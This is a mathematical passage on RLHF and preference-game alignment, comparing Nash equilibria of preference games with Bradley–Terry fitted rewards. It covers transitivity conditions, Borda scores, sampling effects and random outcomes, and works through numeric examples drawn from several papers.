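Dividing by a positive distance doesn't change the sign of a utility difference, so judges prefer y to y' with probability above 1/2 exactly when u(y) > u(y'). The response with the highest utility is therefore the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium, but it may not be dominant.

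### Weak transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity only requires that if a beats or ties b, and b beats or ties c, then a beats or ties c. He and Natenzon prove that this condition is equivalent to the same formula without the triangle inequality. The response with the highest utility is still the equilibrium.

If several responses tie for the highest utility, the von Neumann winners are all the policies that give only those responses, as under Bradley–Terry. This is because any other policy loses more than half the time to a policy that always gives one of the tied responses.

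The judges in the previous section who could not notice small reward differences violate even weak transitivity, because z tied a and a tied y*, but z lost to y*.

Moderate transitivity can require larger majorities for the winner than weak transitivity does. If P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) are both 0.95, moderate transitivity requires P(a ≻ c) to be at least 0.95, while weak transitivity allows 0.51. If P(a ≻ c) is 0.51, a is still the equilibrium response, but against an opponent who always gives c, giving a wins 51% of the time and giving b wins 95%.

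More generally, if the responses y₁, y₂ and so on are ranked from highest to lowest utility, strong transitivity means that y₁ beats every lower response at least as often as it beats y₂. Under moderate transitivity, y₁ beats every lower response at least as often as the smallest majority between neighbours in the ranking. In the frog experiment, where the order is B, A, C, the neighbouring majorities are 63% and 84%, so B has to beat C at least 63% of the time. A developer who has compared only neighbouring responses can therefore put a lower bound on how often the winner beats each of the others. Under weak transitivity, the developer knows only that this is at least half the time.

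### A Condorcet winner alone

Suppose y* is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it is preferred to each other response more than half the time. Then both players always giving y* is an equilibrium, because a player who switches wins less than half the time. This holds even if preferences among the other responses are not transitive.

To see that there is no other, take any equilibrium. Each player gets exactly 1/2, the value of the game. Now suppose one player's policy π' sometimes gives a response other than y*. Against it, always giving y* wins with probability

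P(y* ≻ π') = π'(y*) · 1/2 + Σ π'(y) P(y* ≻ y),

where the sum runs over the other responses. Every P(y* ≻ y) in the sum is above 1/2, so the total is above 1/2. The other player could therefore gain by switching to y*, which contradicts the assumption that this is an equilibrium. Both players must always give y*.

This argument covers equilibria in which the players use different policies, so it does not need the step in Liu and colleagues' proof in which each policy plays against itself. It also uses only the comparisons that involve y*, which are nine of the 45 pairs when there are ten responses. In the table with the two emails, P(B ≻ C) could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the equilibrium.

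If the losing responses form a cycle, as in the four-response table from the first section, no utility can match all the majorities.

### Without a Condorcet winner

Liu and colleagues prove a converse. If no two responses tie and there is no Condorcet winner, then each player's policy in every equilibrium gives at least three different responses. An equilibrium policy has to win at least half the time against every response. If it always gave the same response, some other response would beat it, because there are no ties and no Condorcet winner. If it gave just two responses, one of them would beat the other. An opponent who always gave the stronger one would tie against the same response and beat the weaker one, and so would win more than half the time overall.

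The assumption that there are no ties is necessary, because two equally good paraphrases at the top, as in the previous section, leave no Condorcet winner. Always giving one of them is still an equilibrium. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2018) makes the same assumption for systems that rank search results, because two systems that complex are unlikely to be evenly matched. Ties between paraphrases are much more likely.

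Liu and colleagues show that when there are no ties, the responses divide in a unique way into ordered groups. Each group is either a single response or a set that forms a cycle, and every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one. Equilibrium policies give only responses from the top group. If that group contains one response, it is the Condorcet winner. The equilibrium uses all the responses in a top group of three.

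A larger top group may include responses that have zero probability at equilibrium. In an example from Liu and colleagues, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, while a fourth response, y₄, beats y₁ and loses to y₂ and y₃. Every majority is two to one. All four responses belong to one cycle, but the only equilibrium policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probability 1/3 each. This mixture beats y₄ 5/9 of the time.

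### What it means for a reward to represent preferences

Liu and colleagues also prove, again assuming no ties, that a reward can represent preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A reward represents preferences if r(y) > r(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y'. In the terms used here, such a reward is a utility. It shows which of two responses the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is.

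One half of the theorem is that no score can express a cycle, as explained in the first section. For the other half, if there is no cycle, majority preference ranks the responses from best to worst, and any numbers that decrease along this ranking can serve as scores.

Checking every set of three responses is enough to tell whether the table contains a cycle. If the shortest cycle had more than three members, y₁ would beat y₂, y₂ would beat y₃, and so on, until the last response beat y₁. If the last response also beat y₂, dropping y₁ would leave a shorter cycle. If y₂ beat the last response, then y₁, y₂ and the last response would form a cycle of three. Either way, the original cycle would not be the shortest.

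A reward that represents preferences in this sense may be far from a Bradley–Terry reward. In the example with the two emails, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C correctly give the direction of every majority. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for A over C must equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. Those are 3 to 2 and 9 to 1, so the odds for A over C would have to be 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.93 rather than the 0.65 in the table.

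Duncan Luce gave an exact test for the Bradley–Terry model in 1959. If no probability is zero, a table fits the model exactly when, for every three responses,

P(a ≻ b) P(b ≻ c) P(c ≻ a) = P(a ≻ c) P(c ≻ b) P(b ≻ a).

In the first late-assignment example both sides are 0.05625. With the two emails, the left side is 0.189 and the right side is 0.026.

So Liu and colleagues' claim that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences is about cycles. If preferences have no cycles, some reward ranks the responses correctly, and the response with the highest reward is the equilibrium. But a developer who assumes the Bradley–Terry model may still not find that reward.

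### How much error the result tolerates

Real preferences will not fit a Bradley–Terry table exactly, but the equilibrium often survives the difference. Suppose that every true preference probability is within δ of the corresponding probability in a Bradley–Terry table with rewards r, and let y* have the highest reward. Suppose also that in the Bradley–Terry table y* wins every comparison by more than δ, so that σ(r(y*) − r(y)) > 1/2 + δ for every other response y. Then the true probability satisfies

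P(y* ≻ y) ≥ σ(r(y*) − r(y)) − δ > 1/2.

So y* is a Condorcet winner under the true preferences, and both players still always give it at equilibrium. Under Bradley–Terry, the closest comparison is with the runner-up, so the condition only needs to be checked there. The reward of y* must exceed the runner-up's by more than log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)), which is about 4δ when δ is small. For δ = 0.05, this is about 0.20.

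In the first late-assignment example, a's smallest winning margin is 0.25, against b, so any errors smaller than that leave the equilibrium unchanged. But errors of only 0.08 can break a's dominance. Against c, a wins 90% of the time and b wins 75%. If the true figures were 82% and 83%, b would be the better reply to c.

When the lead is too small to meet this condition, the equilibrium may change completely, but y* remains a good strategy. Against any opponent, its Bradley–Terry probability of winning is at least 1/2, so its true probability of winning is at least 1/2 − δ. Its duality gap, which Wang and colleagues use to measure distance from equilibrium, is therefore at most 2δ. In the previous section's example, where a shift in opinion from 51:49 to 49:51 changes the equilibrium response, a player who kept giving the old response would still win 49% of the time.

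Errors in a trained preference model have a similar effect. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that the Condorcet winner remains the unique solution if the model gets the direction of every majority right and assigns 1/2 to a response compared with itself, even if it gets the sizes of the majorities badly wrong. If the model's two probabilities for each pair add up to 1, the proof above shows that it only needs to get the direction right in comparisons with the Condorcet winner. A developer therefore gains little from estimating the preference between two poor responses more accurately, but a small error between the two best ones can change the equilibrium.

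### The conclusions at each rung

The table assumes at least three responses, no two of which tie. "Not always" means that some but not all preference tables on that rung have a dominant response.

| Assumption about preferences | Is y* dominant? | Is the only equilibrium a single response? | Does that response maximize a utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, or another strictly increasing link on a reward difference | Yes | Yes | Yes, the reward |
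| Simple scalability (strong transitivity) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate utility (moderate transitivity) | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Weak utility (weak transitivity) | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| A Condorcet winner with a cycle below it | Not always | Yes | No utility matches every majority |
| No Condorcet winner | No response is dominant | No, every equilibrium policy mixes at least three | No utility matches every majority |

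## When a fitted Bradley–Terry reward picks the same response

A developer who uses RLHF does not know the true reward, so they maximize an estimate obtained by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons. If preferences follow that model and data are plentiful, the estimate equals the true reward up to a constant, so the same response maximizes both. Many preferences that do not follow the model still have a single best response. Whether that response has the highest fitted reward then depends on the preferences and on which pairs the judges compared.

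Except where noted, assume unlimited data and a separate reward for each response. The prompt stays fixed.

### What the fit reproduces

Let w(z, y) be the share of comparisons that pair response z with response y. The developer chooses the rewards that maximize the sum, over all pairs, of

w(z, y) [ P(z ≻ y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)) + P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) ].

The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so a small increase in r(z) changes the bracket at the rate P(z ≻ y) − σ(r(z) − r(y)), which is the true probability minus the fitted one. At the maximum these differences cancel for every response z:

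Σ w(z, y) P(z ≻ y) = Σ w(z, y) σ(r(z) − r(y)), summing over y.

The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each response, although it may get individual pairs wrong.

Now suppose that both responses in each pair are independent draws from a policy π. Then w(z, y) is proportional to π(z)π(y), and π(z) cancels:

P(z ≻ π) = Σ π(y) σ(r(z) − r(y)).

This is Proposition 2 of Munos and colleagues. The left side is the true Borda score of z under π, and the right side is the score the fitted model predicts. The equation holds for every response that π gives with positive probability, but not necessarily for the others, which never appear in the data.

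The right side is the same increasing function of r(z) for every z, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher fitted reward. Maximizing the fitted reward without a penalty therefore picks the response that wins most often against π.

The name comes from an election method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the same ordering result for pairs drawn uniformly at random. They also covered the case where a response wins every comparison, so that no finite reward is high enough. A small penalty on large rewards fixes this without changing the order, because it only adds a multiple of r(z) to the right side.

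The result held in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and an option from 0.8 upwards was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The average value rises steadily to 1. The Borda score falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because a risky option beats a safe one only half the time. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda score.

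*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two training methods as voting rules. Without a penalty, RLHF picks the option with the highest Borda score, while the preference game gives a maximal lottery. The two methods therefore pick the same response when these rules agree.

### How the reward depends on the data

Munos and colleagues also prove (Theorem 2) that the fitted reward depends on π whenever the Bradley–Terry model does not fit exactly. Suppose the reward fitted under π gives the wrong probability that y beats y', and that a new policy follows π half the time and gives y' the other half. The true and predicted win rates of y are equal against π but differ against y', so they differ against the new policy. The old reward no longer satisfies the equation, and a developer who samples from the new policy will fit a different reward.

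They present this as an advantage of preference models. A preference model can learn each pair's probability separately, so with enough data, how often a pair appears does not affect the answer. A finite dataset weakens this advantage, since the model will be less accurate on pairs that are rare or missing in the data.

A fitted reward can change with the data and still have the same maximizer. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this if no two responses tie. Suppose a majority prefers a to b. The dominance proof in the previous section shows that a does at least as well as b against any third response that does not beat a. If a response z does beat a, strong transitivity requires z to beat b at least as often as it beats a, so a still does at least as well as b. Against a and b, a does strictly better than b, because a wins half the time against itself and more than half the time against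 b. So a has a higher Borda score than b under every policy that gives all responses some probability. The fitted reward therefore ranks all the responses correctly, and RLHF and the preference game both select the top one.

The four-response table in the previous section, which no link on a reward difference can fit, is an example. Under uniform sampling the Borda scores of a, b, c and d are 0.71, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.30. The fitted model predicts that judges prefer c to d 66% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, but it ranks the responses correctly.

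Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to uniformly random pairs ranks responses by their average value if judges perceive each response's value with an independent error from the same distribution, and the errors meet a mild condition. This covers normally distributed errors with equal variance, the simplest case of Thurstone's model. Those preferences satisfy strong transitivity, so the argument above extends the result to any policy that gives every response nonzero probability.

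### When the fit picks a losing response

Moderate transitivity is not enough. In the previous section's example, the equilibrium response is A, speaking to the professor, rather than B, the good email, or C, the misspelt one. Under uniform sampling, however, the Borda scores are

- A: (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.65)/3 = 0.583,
- B: (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.90)/3 = 0.600,
- C: (0.35 + 0.10 + 0.50)/3 = 0.317.

With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.20 for A and 1.27 for B. RLHF picks B, even though A beats B 60% of the time.

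| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| A over C | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The fitted model predicts the right total number of wins for each response, but it assigns some of them to the wrong opponents. B's reward is high because B beats the misspelt email so often, and the model can't fit those wins without also raising B's predicted win rate against A.

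*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simpler case with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest fitted reward. But three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green. If green were not an option, blue would get the highest fitted reward.

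The response with the highest fitted reward wins at least half the time against π, the policy that generated the data. This is because π ties with itself, so the average Borda score, weighted by π, is always 1/2. A response that loses to every other response scores below 1/2, so RLHF cannot pick it if the data cover all the responses. A Condorcet winner always scores above 1/2, but another response may score higher, as A does.

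### Changing the mix of responses

B is the better reply to any policy that produces C with probability above 2/7, so the fitted reward favours B exactly when C makes up more than 2/7 of the sampled responses. Under uniform sampling, C's share is 1/3, just above this threshold.

Small changes to the pool can reverse the result. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of B that does as well as B in every comparison. With four responses sampled equally, C's share falls to 1/4, and the scores become 0.5875 for A and 0.575 for B, so A now has the highest reward. Adding another misspelt email instead would raise C's share to 1/2 and increase B's lead. Neither change affects the equilibrium, which is still to give A.

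The Condorcet winner can still have the highest fitted reward when the other responses form a cycle. In the table from Liu and colleagues in the first section, y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle, and a majority prefers y₄ to each of them. Under uniform sampling, y₄ has the highest Borda score, 0.515, and so the highest fitted reward. If the data policy instead gives y₁ 70% of the time and the others 10% each, y₃ scores 0.526 and y₄ 0.524, so y₄ no longer has the highest fitted reward. Liu and colleagues note that RLHF can collapse to a response other than the Condorcet winner, and in this example whether it does depends only on the sampling.

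A developer can reduce this risk by sampling from a policy that already gives good responses. Let m be the smallest margin by which the Condorcet winner y* exceeds 1/2 against another response. Against y*, any other response does at least m worse than y* itself. Against any other opponent, it can do at most 1/2 − m better, because y* wins with probability at least 1/2 + m and no response can win more often than always. So y* has the highest Borda score whenever

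π(y*) m > (1 − π(y*)) (1/2 − m),

which simplifies to π(y*) > 1 − 2m. With A's margin of 0.10, the fit is sure to pick A if A makes up more than 80% of the samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in the email example it is enough for C to stay below 2/7.

Collecting new comparisons after training can also help. Suppose the first round of RLHF picks B, and the developer then samples from a policy that gives B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each. Most comparisons are now against B, so A scores about 0.60 and B about 0.52, and the second fit picks A.

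*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that RLHF picks the Condorcet winner if a single judge labels each pair. This is probably because every preference in such data is 0 or 1, so a response that wins all its comparisons also has the most wins. The result is compatible with the examples above because the winner according to those labels may not be the population's winner. If independent judges each label one of the three email pairs, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39, and B wins both with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The labels form a cycle about one time in five. A reward model that gives similar responses similar rewards also pools labels across them, which brings back the averages behind the Borda result.

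### Uneven pairing

The Borda result requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same policy. A dataset might instead pair each answer from a new model with one from an older model, or omit pairs that seem too easy. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the fitted reward still picks the right response as long as a chain of comparisons connects every two responses, because the true rewards match every pair. If the model is wrong, uneven pairing can give the wrong response the highest fitted reward, even when preferences satisfy strong transitivity.

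Four new responses have utilities of 0 for C, 1 for D, 1.9 for A and 2 for B. Preferences follow Thurstone's model, so the probability of preferring one response to another is Φ of the first response's utility minus the second's. Judges compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C.

| Comparison | Utility difference | Probability | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1.9 | 0.971 | 3.52 |
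| B over D | 1.0 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| D over C | 1.0 | 0.841 | 1.67 |

The three comparisons form a chain with no loops, so the fitted rewards can match each probability exactly. A's reward is 3.52 above C's, and B's is about 3.34 above C's, the sum of two steps of 1.67. RLHF therefore picks A, but judges would prefer B to A 54% of the time.

The error arises because the logistic function approaches 1 more slowly than the normal one, so doubling a utility difference more than doubles the reward difference that the logistic link needs to match it. The data measure A's lead over C in one long step and B's in two short ones. The two short steps give B a reward lead of 3.34, whereas a direct comparison with C would have given 3.76, so A's and B's leads are not comparable under the wrong link.

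If the developer had drawn pairs independently from any policy that sometimes gives each of the four responses, the fitted reward would have ranked B first, because Thurstone's preferences with equal variances satisfy strong transitivity. The fit also ranks B first if judges compare the missing pair, A and B, as often as each of the other three pairs. It then predicts that B beats A 53% of the time.

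Real comparison data are very sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public chatbot contest that produced more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. No chain of comparisons links most responses, so the developer has to rely on a neural network to predict rewards from features of the text.

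Sun and colleagues prove that such a network can recover the true reward differences as data accumulate, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward is a smooth enough function of those features. Their error bound for a reward difference contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the preference probability, so they recommend comparing responses with similar rewards. Mistaking 50% for 51% changes the reward difference by 0.04, but mistaking 97% for 98% changes it by about 0.42. Comparing responses with similar rewards also helps when the link function is wrong, because the logistic and normal functions differ most for large majorities.

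### Fitting only the order

A developer who needs only the best response may not need to estimate exact probabilities. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks responses as the true reward does. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would qualify. They note that order consistency is enough for methods such as generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward.

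The true reward is unknown, so the measure used is how often the reward model's order agrees with the judges' labels. The assumption is that a judge is more likely to label a pair correctly when the true rewards are further apart, which holds in both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

Taken literally, this criterion always ranks a Condorcet winner y* first if the data compare y* with every other response, even if some pairs appear more often than others. The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't guarantee this. If a ranking places other responses above y*, moving y* to the top changes only its order relative to those responses. A majority prefers y* to each of them, so the move increases agreement with the labels. In the email example with equal numbers of each pair, the order A, B, C agrees with 71.7% of labels, while the Bradley–Terry order B, A, C agrees with 65%.

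The criterion still cannot determine how to order responses that were not compared in the data. In the Thurstone chain, the fitted reward orders all three compared pairs correctly but still picks the wrong response. A reward that ranked B above A would agree with the labels equally often.

Sun and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how well a reward model's order matches the true one, but it applies only when the reward model agrees with more than 85% of labels. Even the correct order often agrees with fewer. In the first late-assignment example, which fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the correct order agrees with only 80% of labels when judges compare each pair equally often.

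Finding the ranking with the highest agreement is difficult, so Sun and colleagues instead propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They tested both this and the Bradley–Terry fit in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, and present the classifier as a practical, more flexible alternative.

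The classifier does not solve the problems described here. With enough data and a separate prediction for each response, it learns each response's win rate in the data. In the emails example, when judges compare the three responses equally often, B wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins 62.5%, so the classifier also picks B. In the Thurstone chain, A wins 97% of its comparisons with C and B wins 84% of its comparisons with D, so the classifier puts A even further ahead than the Bradley–Terry fit does. The classifier can also fail on uneven data even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because it ignores the strength of each response's opponents.

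### When comparisons cannot identify the best policy

Ranking outcomes in the right order is no longer enough to find the action with the highest expected reward when an action has random outcomes. Wang and colleagues use such actions in two impossibility results, Lemmas 2 and 3, to show that a developer can know every preference probability and still not know the best policy.

Lemma 2 concerns the case where the link is unknown. Suppose judges prefer outcome s₁ to s₂ with probability 0.7, s₂ to s₃ with probability 0.8, and s₁ to s₃ with probability 0.903. Rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 give these probabilities under the logistic link. Rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 give the same probabilities under a link that is linear up to a reward difference of 0.3 and less steep beyond it.

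Suppose action b always leads to s₂, while action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39. The expected reward of b is 0 under both links. The expected reward of a is about −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other, so the best action depends on which link is correct. The printed proof reverses the two probabilities, which would make b the best action under both links, so the argument needs the values given here.

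In Lemma 3, the developer knows the link, but it is the all-or-nothing link from earlier, which is flat. Judges always prefer s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃. Action a now leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, and b again leads to s₂. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃ make b the better action, and rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 make a better. Both sets of rewards produce the same comparisons, so more data cannot distinguish them.

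Both lemmas need the random outcomes, because every reward function in them ranks s₁ first.

To avoid both problems, Wang and colleagues assume a known link whose slope is at least some positive number α over the range of possible reward differences. Their bound on the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/α². For the logistic link, the slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 but about 0.018 at a difference of 4. Other things equal, allowing differences as large as 4 makes the bound about 200 times larger than it would be if the slope stayed at 0.25.

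## Restricted policies and random outcomes

When actions have random outcomes, the action with the highest expected reward can lose the preference game under the Bradley–Terry model, even if the developer knows the reward exactly. The policy with the highest expected reward can also lose when responses have fixed rewards, if no allowed policy always gives the best response. In both cases the players choose between distributions of reward, and one distribution may have a higher average while another wins more comparisons.

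Suppose the opponent always gives a response with reward s. A policy π has expected reward Σ π(y) r(y), and it wins with probability Σ π(y) σ(r(y) − s). Every extra unit of reward counts equally toward expected reward, but it counts more toward the win probability when the two responses are close in reward than when one is far ahead. Raising the difference r(y) − s from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the win probability, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds about one. A policy that always gives the highest-reward response y* maximizes both sums, so the shape of σ can affect which policy is best only when that policy isn't available.

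### A restricted game

Munos and colleagues show this with the three responses from the earlier worked example, whose rewards are 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃. They now allow only policies that give y₁ twice as often as y₂, so a player can't give y₂, the best response, without also giving y₁, the worst. Every allowed policy is a mixture of two policies, one that gives y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third, and one that always gives y₃.

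| Policy | Expected reward | Wins against the y₁–y₂ mixture | Wins against y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ with probability 2/3, y₂ with probability 1/3 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| always y₃ | 0.693 | 0.505 | 0.500 |

The y₁–y₂ mixture has the highest expected reward of any allowed policy, but y₃ beats it with probability (2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99, just over half. Always giving y₃ is therefore the better reply to both extremes, and so to every allowed policy, which makes it the only equilibrium.

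The margin is small because expected reward and win rate disagree only over a narrow range in this example. If the reward of y₂ were log k, the mixture would have a higher expected reward than y₃ for any k above 8, but it would beat y₃ more than half the time only for k above 10. A harsher restriction produces a much larger conflict. If players had to give y₁ four times as often as y₂, raising the reward of y₂ would increase the mixture's expected reward without limit, but the mixture would never beat y₃ more than (4/5)(1/3) + 1/5 = 7/15 of the time.

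Munos and colleagues add that a strong KL penalty can act as a soft version of such a restriction.

### When the two goals still agree

Restricting the allowed policies doesn't change the equilibrium as long as the policy that always gives y* is still allowed, because it is still the only best reply to every allowed policy.

The two goals can also agree without it. Suppose no policy may give any response more than half the time. In the same example, the best policy then gives y₂ and y₃ half the time each. For any level of reward, this policy is at least as likely to reach that level as any other allowed policy, a property called first-order stochastic dominance. A policy with this property maximizes the average of every increasing function of reward, including expected reward and the win probability against any opponent.

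A language model cannot give y* with complete certainty, because it computes token probabilities with a function called the softmax, which never gives exactly 0 or 1. This restriction hardly matters, because a policy that gives y* with probability 1 − ε wins at least (1 − ε)/2 of the time against any opponent. With ε = 0.02, it wins at least 49% of the time.

A linear link removes the conflict altogether. If F(t) = 1/2 + kt for every reward difference that can arise, then

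P(π ≻ π') = 1/2 + k × (expected reward of π − expected reward of π'),

and the game ranks all distributions by expected reward. No other link guarantees this. Consider a gamble that gains t with probability u/(t + u) and otherwise loses u, compared with a certain reward. Its expected gain is zero, so judges would have to choose it exactly half the time. This requires u(F(t) − 1/2) = t(F(u) − 1/2), which means that (F(t) − 1/2)/t is the same for every t, so F is linear.

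The logistic function is nearly linear when the reward difference t is small, staying within |t|³/48 of the line 1/2 + t/4. If all rewards lie within 0.5 of one another, a policy whose expected reward exceeds another's by more than about 0.01 also beats it more than half the time. Expected reward and win rate can therefore conflict seriously only when judges prefer some outcomes to others by large majorities.

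### Models that share parameters across prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that improves its answers to one kind of prompt may worsen its answers to other kinds. The developer then has to choose between whole models.

Suppose a developer can choose only between a brief model and a thorough one, and users send three prompts equally often. The brief model's reward is higher by 2 on each of the first two prompts, and the thorough model's is higher by 6 on the third. The thorough model's expected reward is therefore higher by (6 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ 0.67. But judges prefer the brief model 59% of the time, because it wins 88% of comparisons on each of the first two prompts. Increasing the thorough model's lead on the third prompt would barely change the 59%, since it already wins 99.8% of comparisons there.

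With three models, the game may not even have a single winner. The entries below are rewards.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Model B** | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Model C** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A's reward is higher than B's by 2 on two prompts and lower by 4 on the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats B 59% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A in the same way. This is Condorcet's cycle with prompts in place of voters. Preferences on each prompt follow the Bradley–Terry model, yet the equilibrium is to pick one of the three models at random. All three have the same expected reward, so a slight improvement to any one of them would give it the highest expected reward, but another model would still beat it.

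A model that gave the best available response to each prompt would beat each of the three models 79% of the time. Large models can vary their answers a great deal from prompt to prompt, so they are probably closer to this model than to those in the examples. But a developer comparing a few finished models can choose only among those models, as in the table, and the one with the highest average reward need not be the one judges prefer.

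### Actions with random outcomes

In reinforcement learning, transitions determine what happens after each action. They are deterministic if the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Wang and colleagues' preference game also allows random transitions. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment, where random outcomes are independent of the other player's, and a judge compares the two trajectories, the full records of what each player did and what followed. Wang and colleagues state without proof that if preferences come from a reward and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected reward.

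This follows from the dominance proof, with trajectories in place of responses. When transitions are deterministic, a player can choose actions that are certain to produce the highest-reward trajectory. The starting point can still be random, because the player knows it before acting, just as a model receives the prompt before it responds.

Luck that comes after the choice is different. The player can choose an action but not its outcome, so each action is a fixed distribution over outcomes, like the forced mixture of y₁ and y₂. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, while another gives 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The gamble has an expected reward of 3, but the probability that judges prefer its outcome is

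0.3 × σ(9) + 0.7 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.300 + 0.188 = 0.488.

With only these two actions, the equilibrium is always to take the certain reward, while the policy that maximizes expected reward always gambles. A larger prize would not change the equilibrium, because the gamble already wins the comparison almost every time the prize comes up. The equilibrium would switch to gambling only if the chance of the prize rose above about 32%, whereas gambling has the higher expected reward at any chance above 10%.

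The game can also favour a risky option over a safe one with a higher expected reward. Suppose an agent can do a routine job with reward 0, or use a method that has a 90% chance of reward 1 and a 10% chance of destroying the user's files, with reward −10. The risky method has an expected reward of −0.1, but it wins 66% of comparisons with the routine job, because a disaster can lose only one comparison, however bad it is.

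Reward maximization narrowly rejects the risky method here. If the disaster's reward were −8 instead of −10, the method's expected reward would be +0.1, and reward maximization would choose it. Judges would prefer the routine result to the disaster 99.97% of the time with a reward of −8 and 99.995% of the time with −10. Ordinary comparison data could hardly distinguish the two, so a developer who fits a reward to such data cannot count on reward maximization to avoid rare disasters either.

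Expected Bradley–Terry reward is also not obviously the right goal. A reward difference of 10 means that judges prefer one outcome at odds of about 22,000 to 1, which shows how reliably they prefer it but not necessarily how much more it is worth. The average is more meaningful if judges perceive a real value with errors of a fixed size, as in the derivation from random errors. Even then, the judges' preferences don't determine how much risk to accept for a higher average, because the judges see only the results.

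Judges could answer this question if they compared the actions before seeing the outcomes. If they knew the odds and valued each action by its expected reward, they would prefer the gamble, with its expected reward of 3, to the certain reward of 1 with probability σ(3 − 1) ≈ 0.88. Actions would then take the place of responses, and the game and reward maximization would again select the same action. Wang and colleagues instead have judges compare trajectories that have already occurred.

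*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) states, without the condition on transitions, that whenever a reward explains the preferences, the equilibrium coincides with the optimal policy for that reward. The paper's setting allows random transitions, so the gamble is a counterexample. The paper also assumes only that the set of policies is compact and convex, which means roughly that it includes its own limits and every mixture of its members. The restricted set from Munos and colleagues meets this assumption, so the claim can fail even without random transitions. The claim does hold if the link is strictly increasing and the model gives one response to each prompt and may use any policy.

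### The best action can depend on the opponent

With random outcomes, an action can win the game without being dominant. Suppose a player can choose between a certain reward of 3 and a gamble that gives a reward of 8 with 20% probability and 0 otherwise. Against an opponent who always gets 1, the certain reward wins 88% of the time and the gamble 41%. Against an opponent who always gets 5, the certain reward wins 12% of the time and the gamble 20%. The gamble does better there, despite its expected reward of 1.6, because only it can yield more than 5.

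In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) build this dependence into their method for conversations. They value each move by the probability that the final conversation will beat one produced by a comparison policy, with an added KL penalty. The comparison policy starts from the beginning of the conversation, not from the current point, because the judge will compare two complete conversations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the value of a move depends only on the rewards that follow it.

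### Dice that beat one another in a cycle

Random outcomes can also produce cycles, even when everyone agrees on the order of the outcomes. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three policies that each pick a number at random from their own set: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} or {3, 5, 7}. Judges always prefer the higher number. The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, because 9 beats all three of the second policy's numbers, and 2 and 4 each beat 1. The second policy beats the third, and the third beats the first, also with probability 5/9.

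The cycle can occur even when judges sometimes make mistakes. The last column gives the probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model when each outcome's reward equals its number.

| Comparison | Higher number always wins | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 9} over {1, 6, 8} | 55.6% | 50.3% |
| {1, 6, 8} over {3, 5, 7} | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| {3, 5, 7} over {2, 4, 9} | 55.6% | 53.0% |

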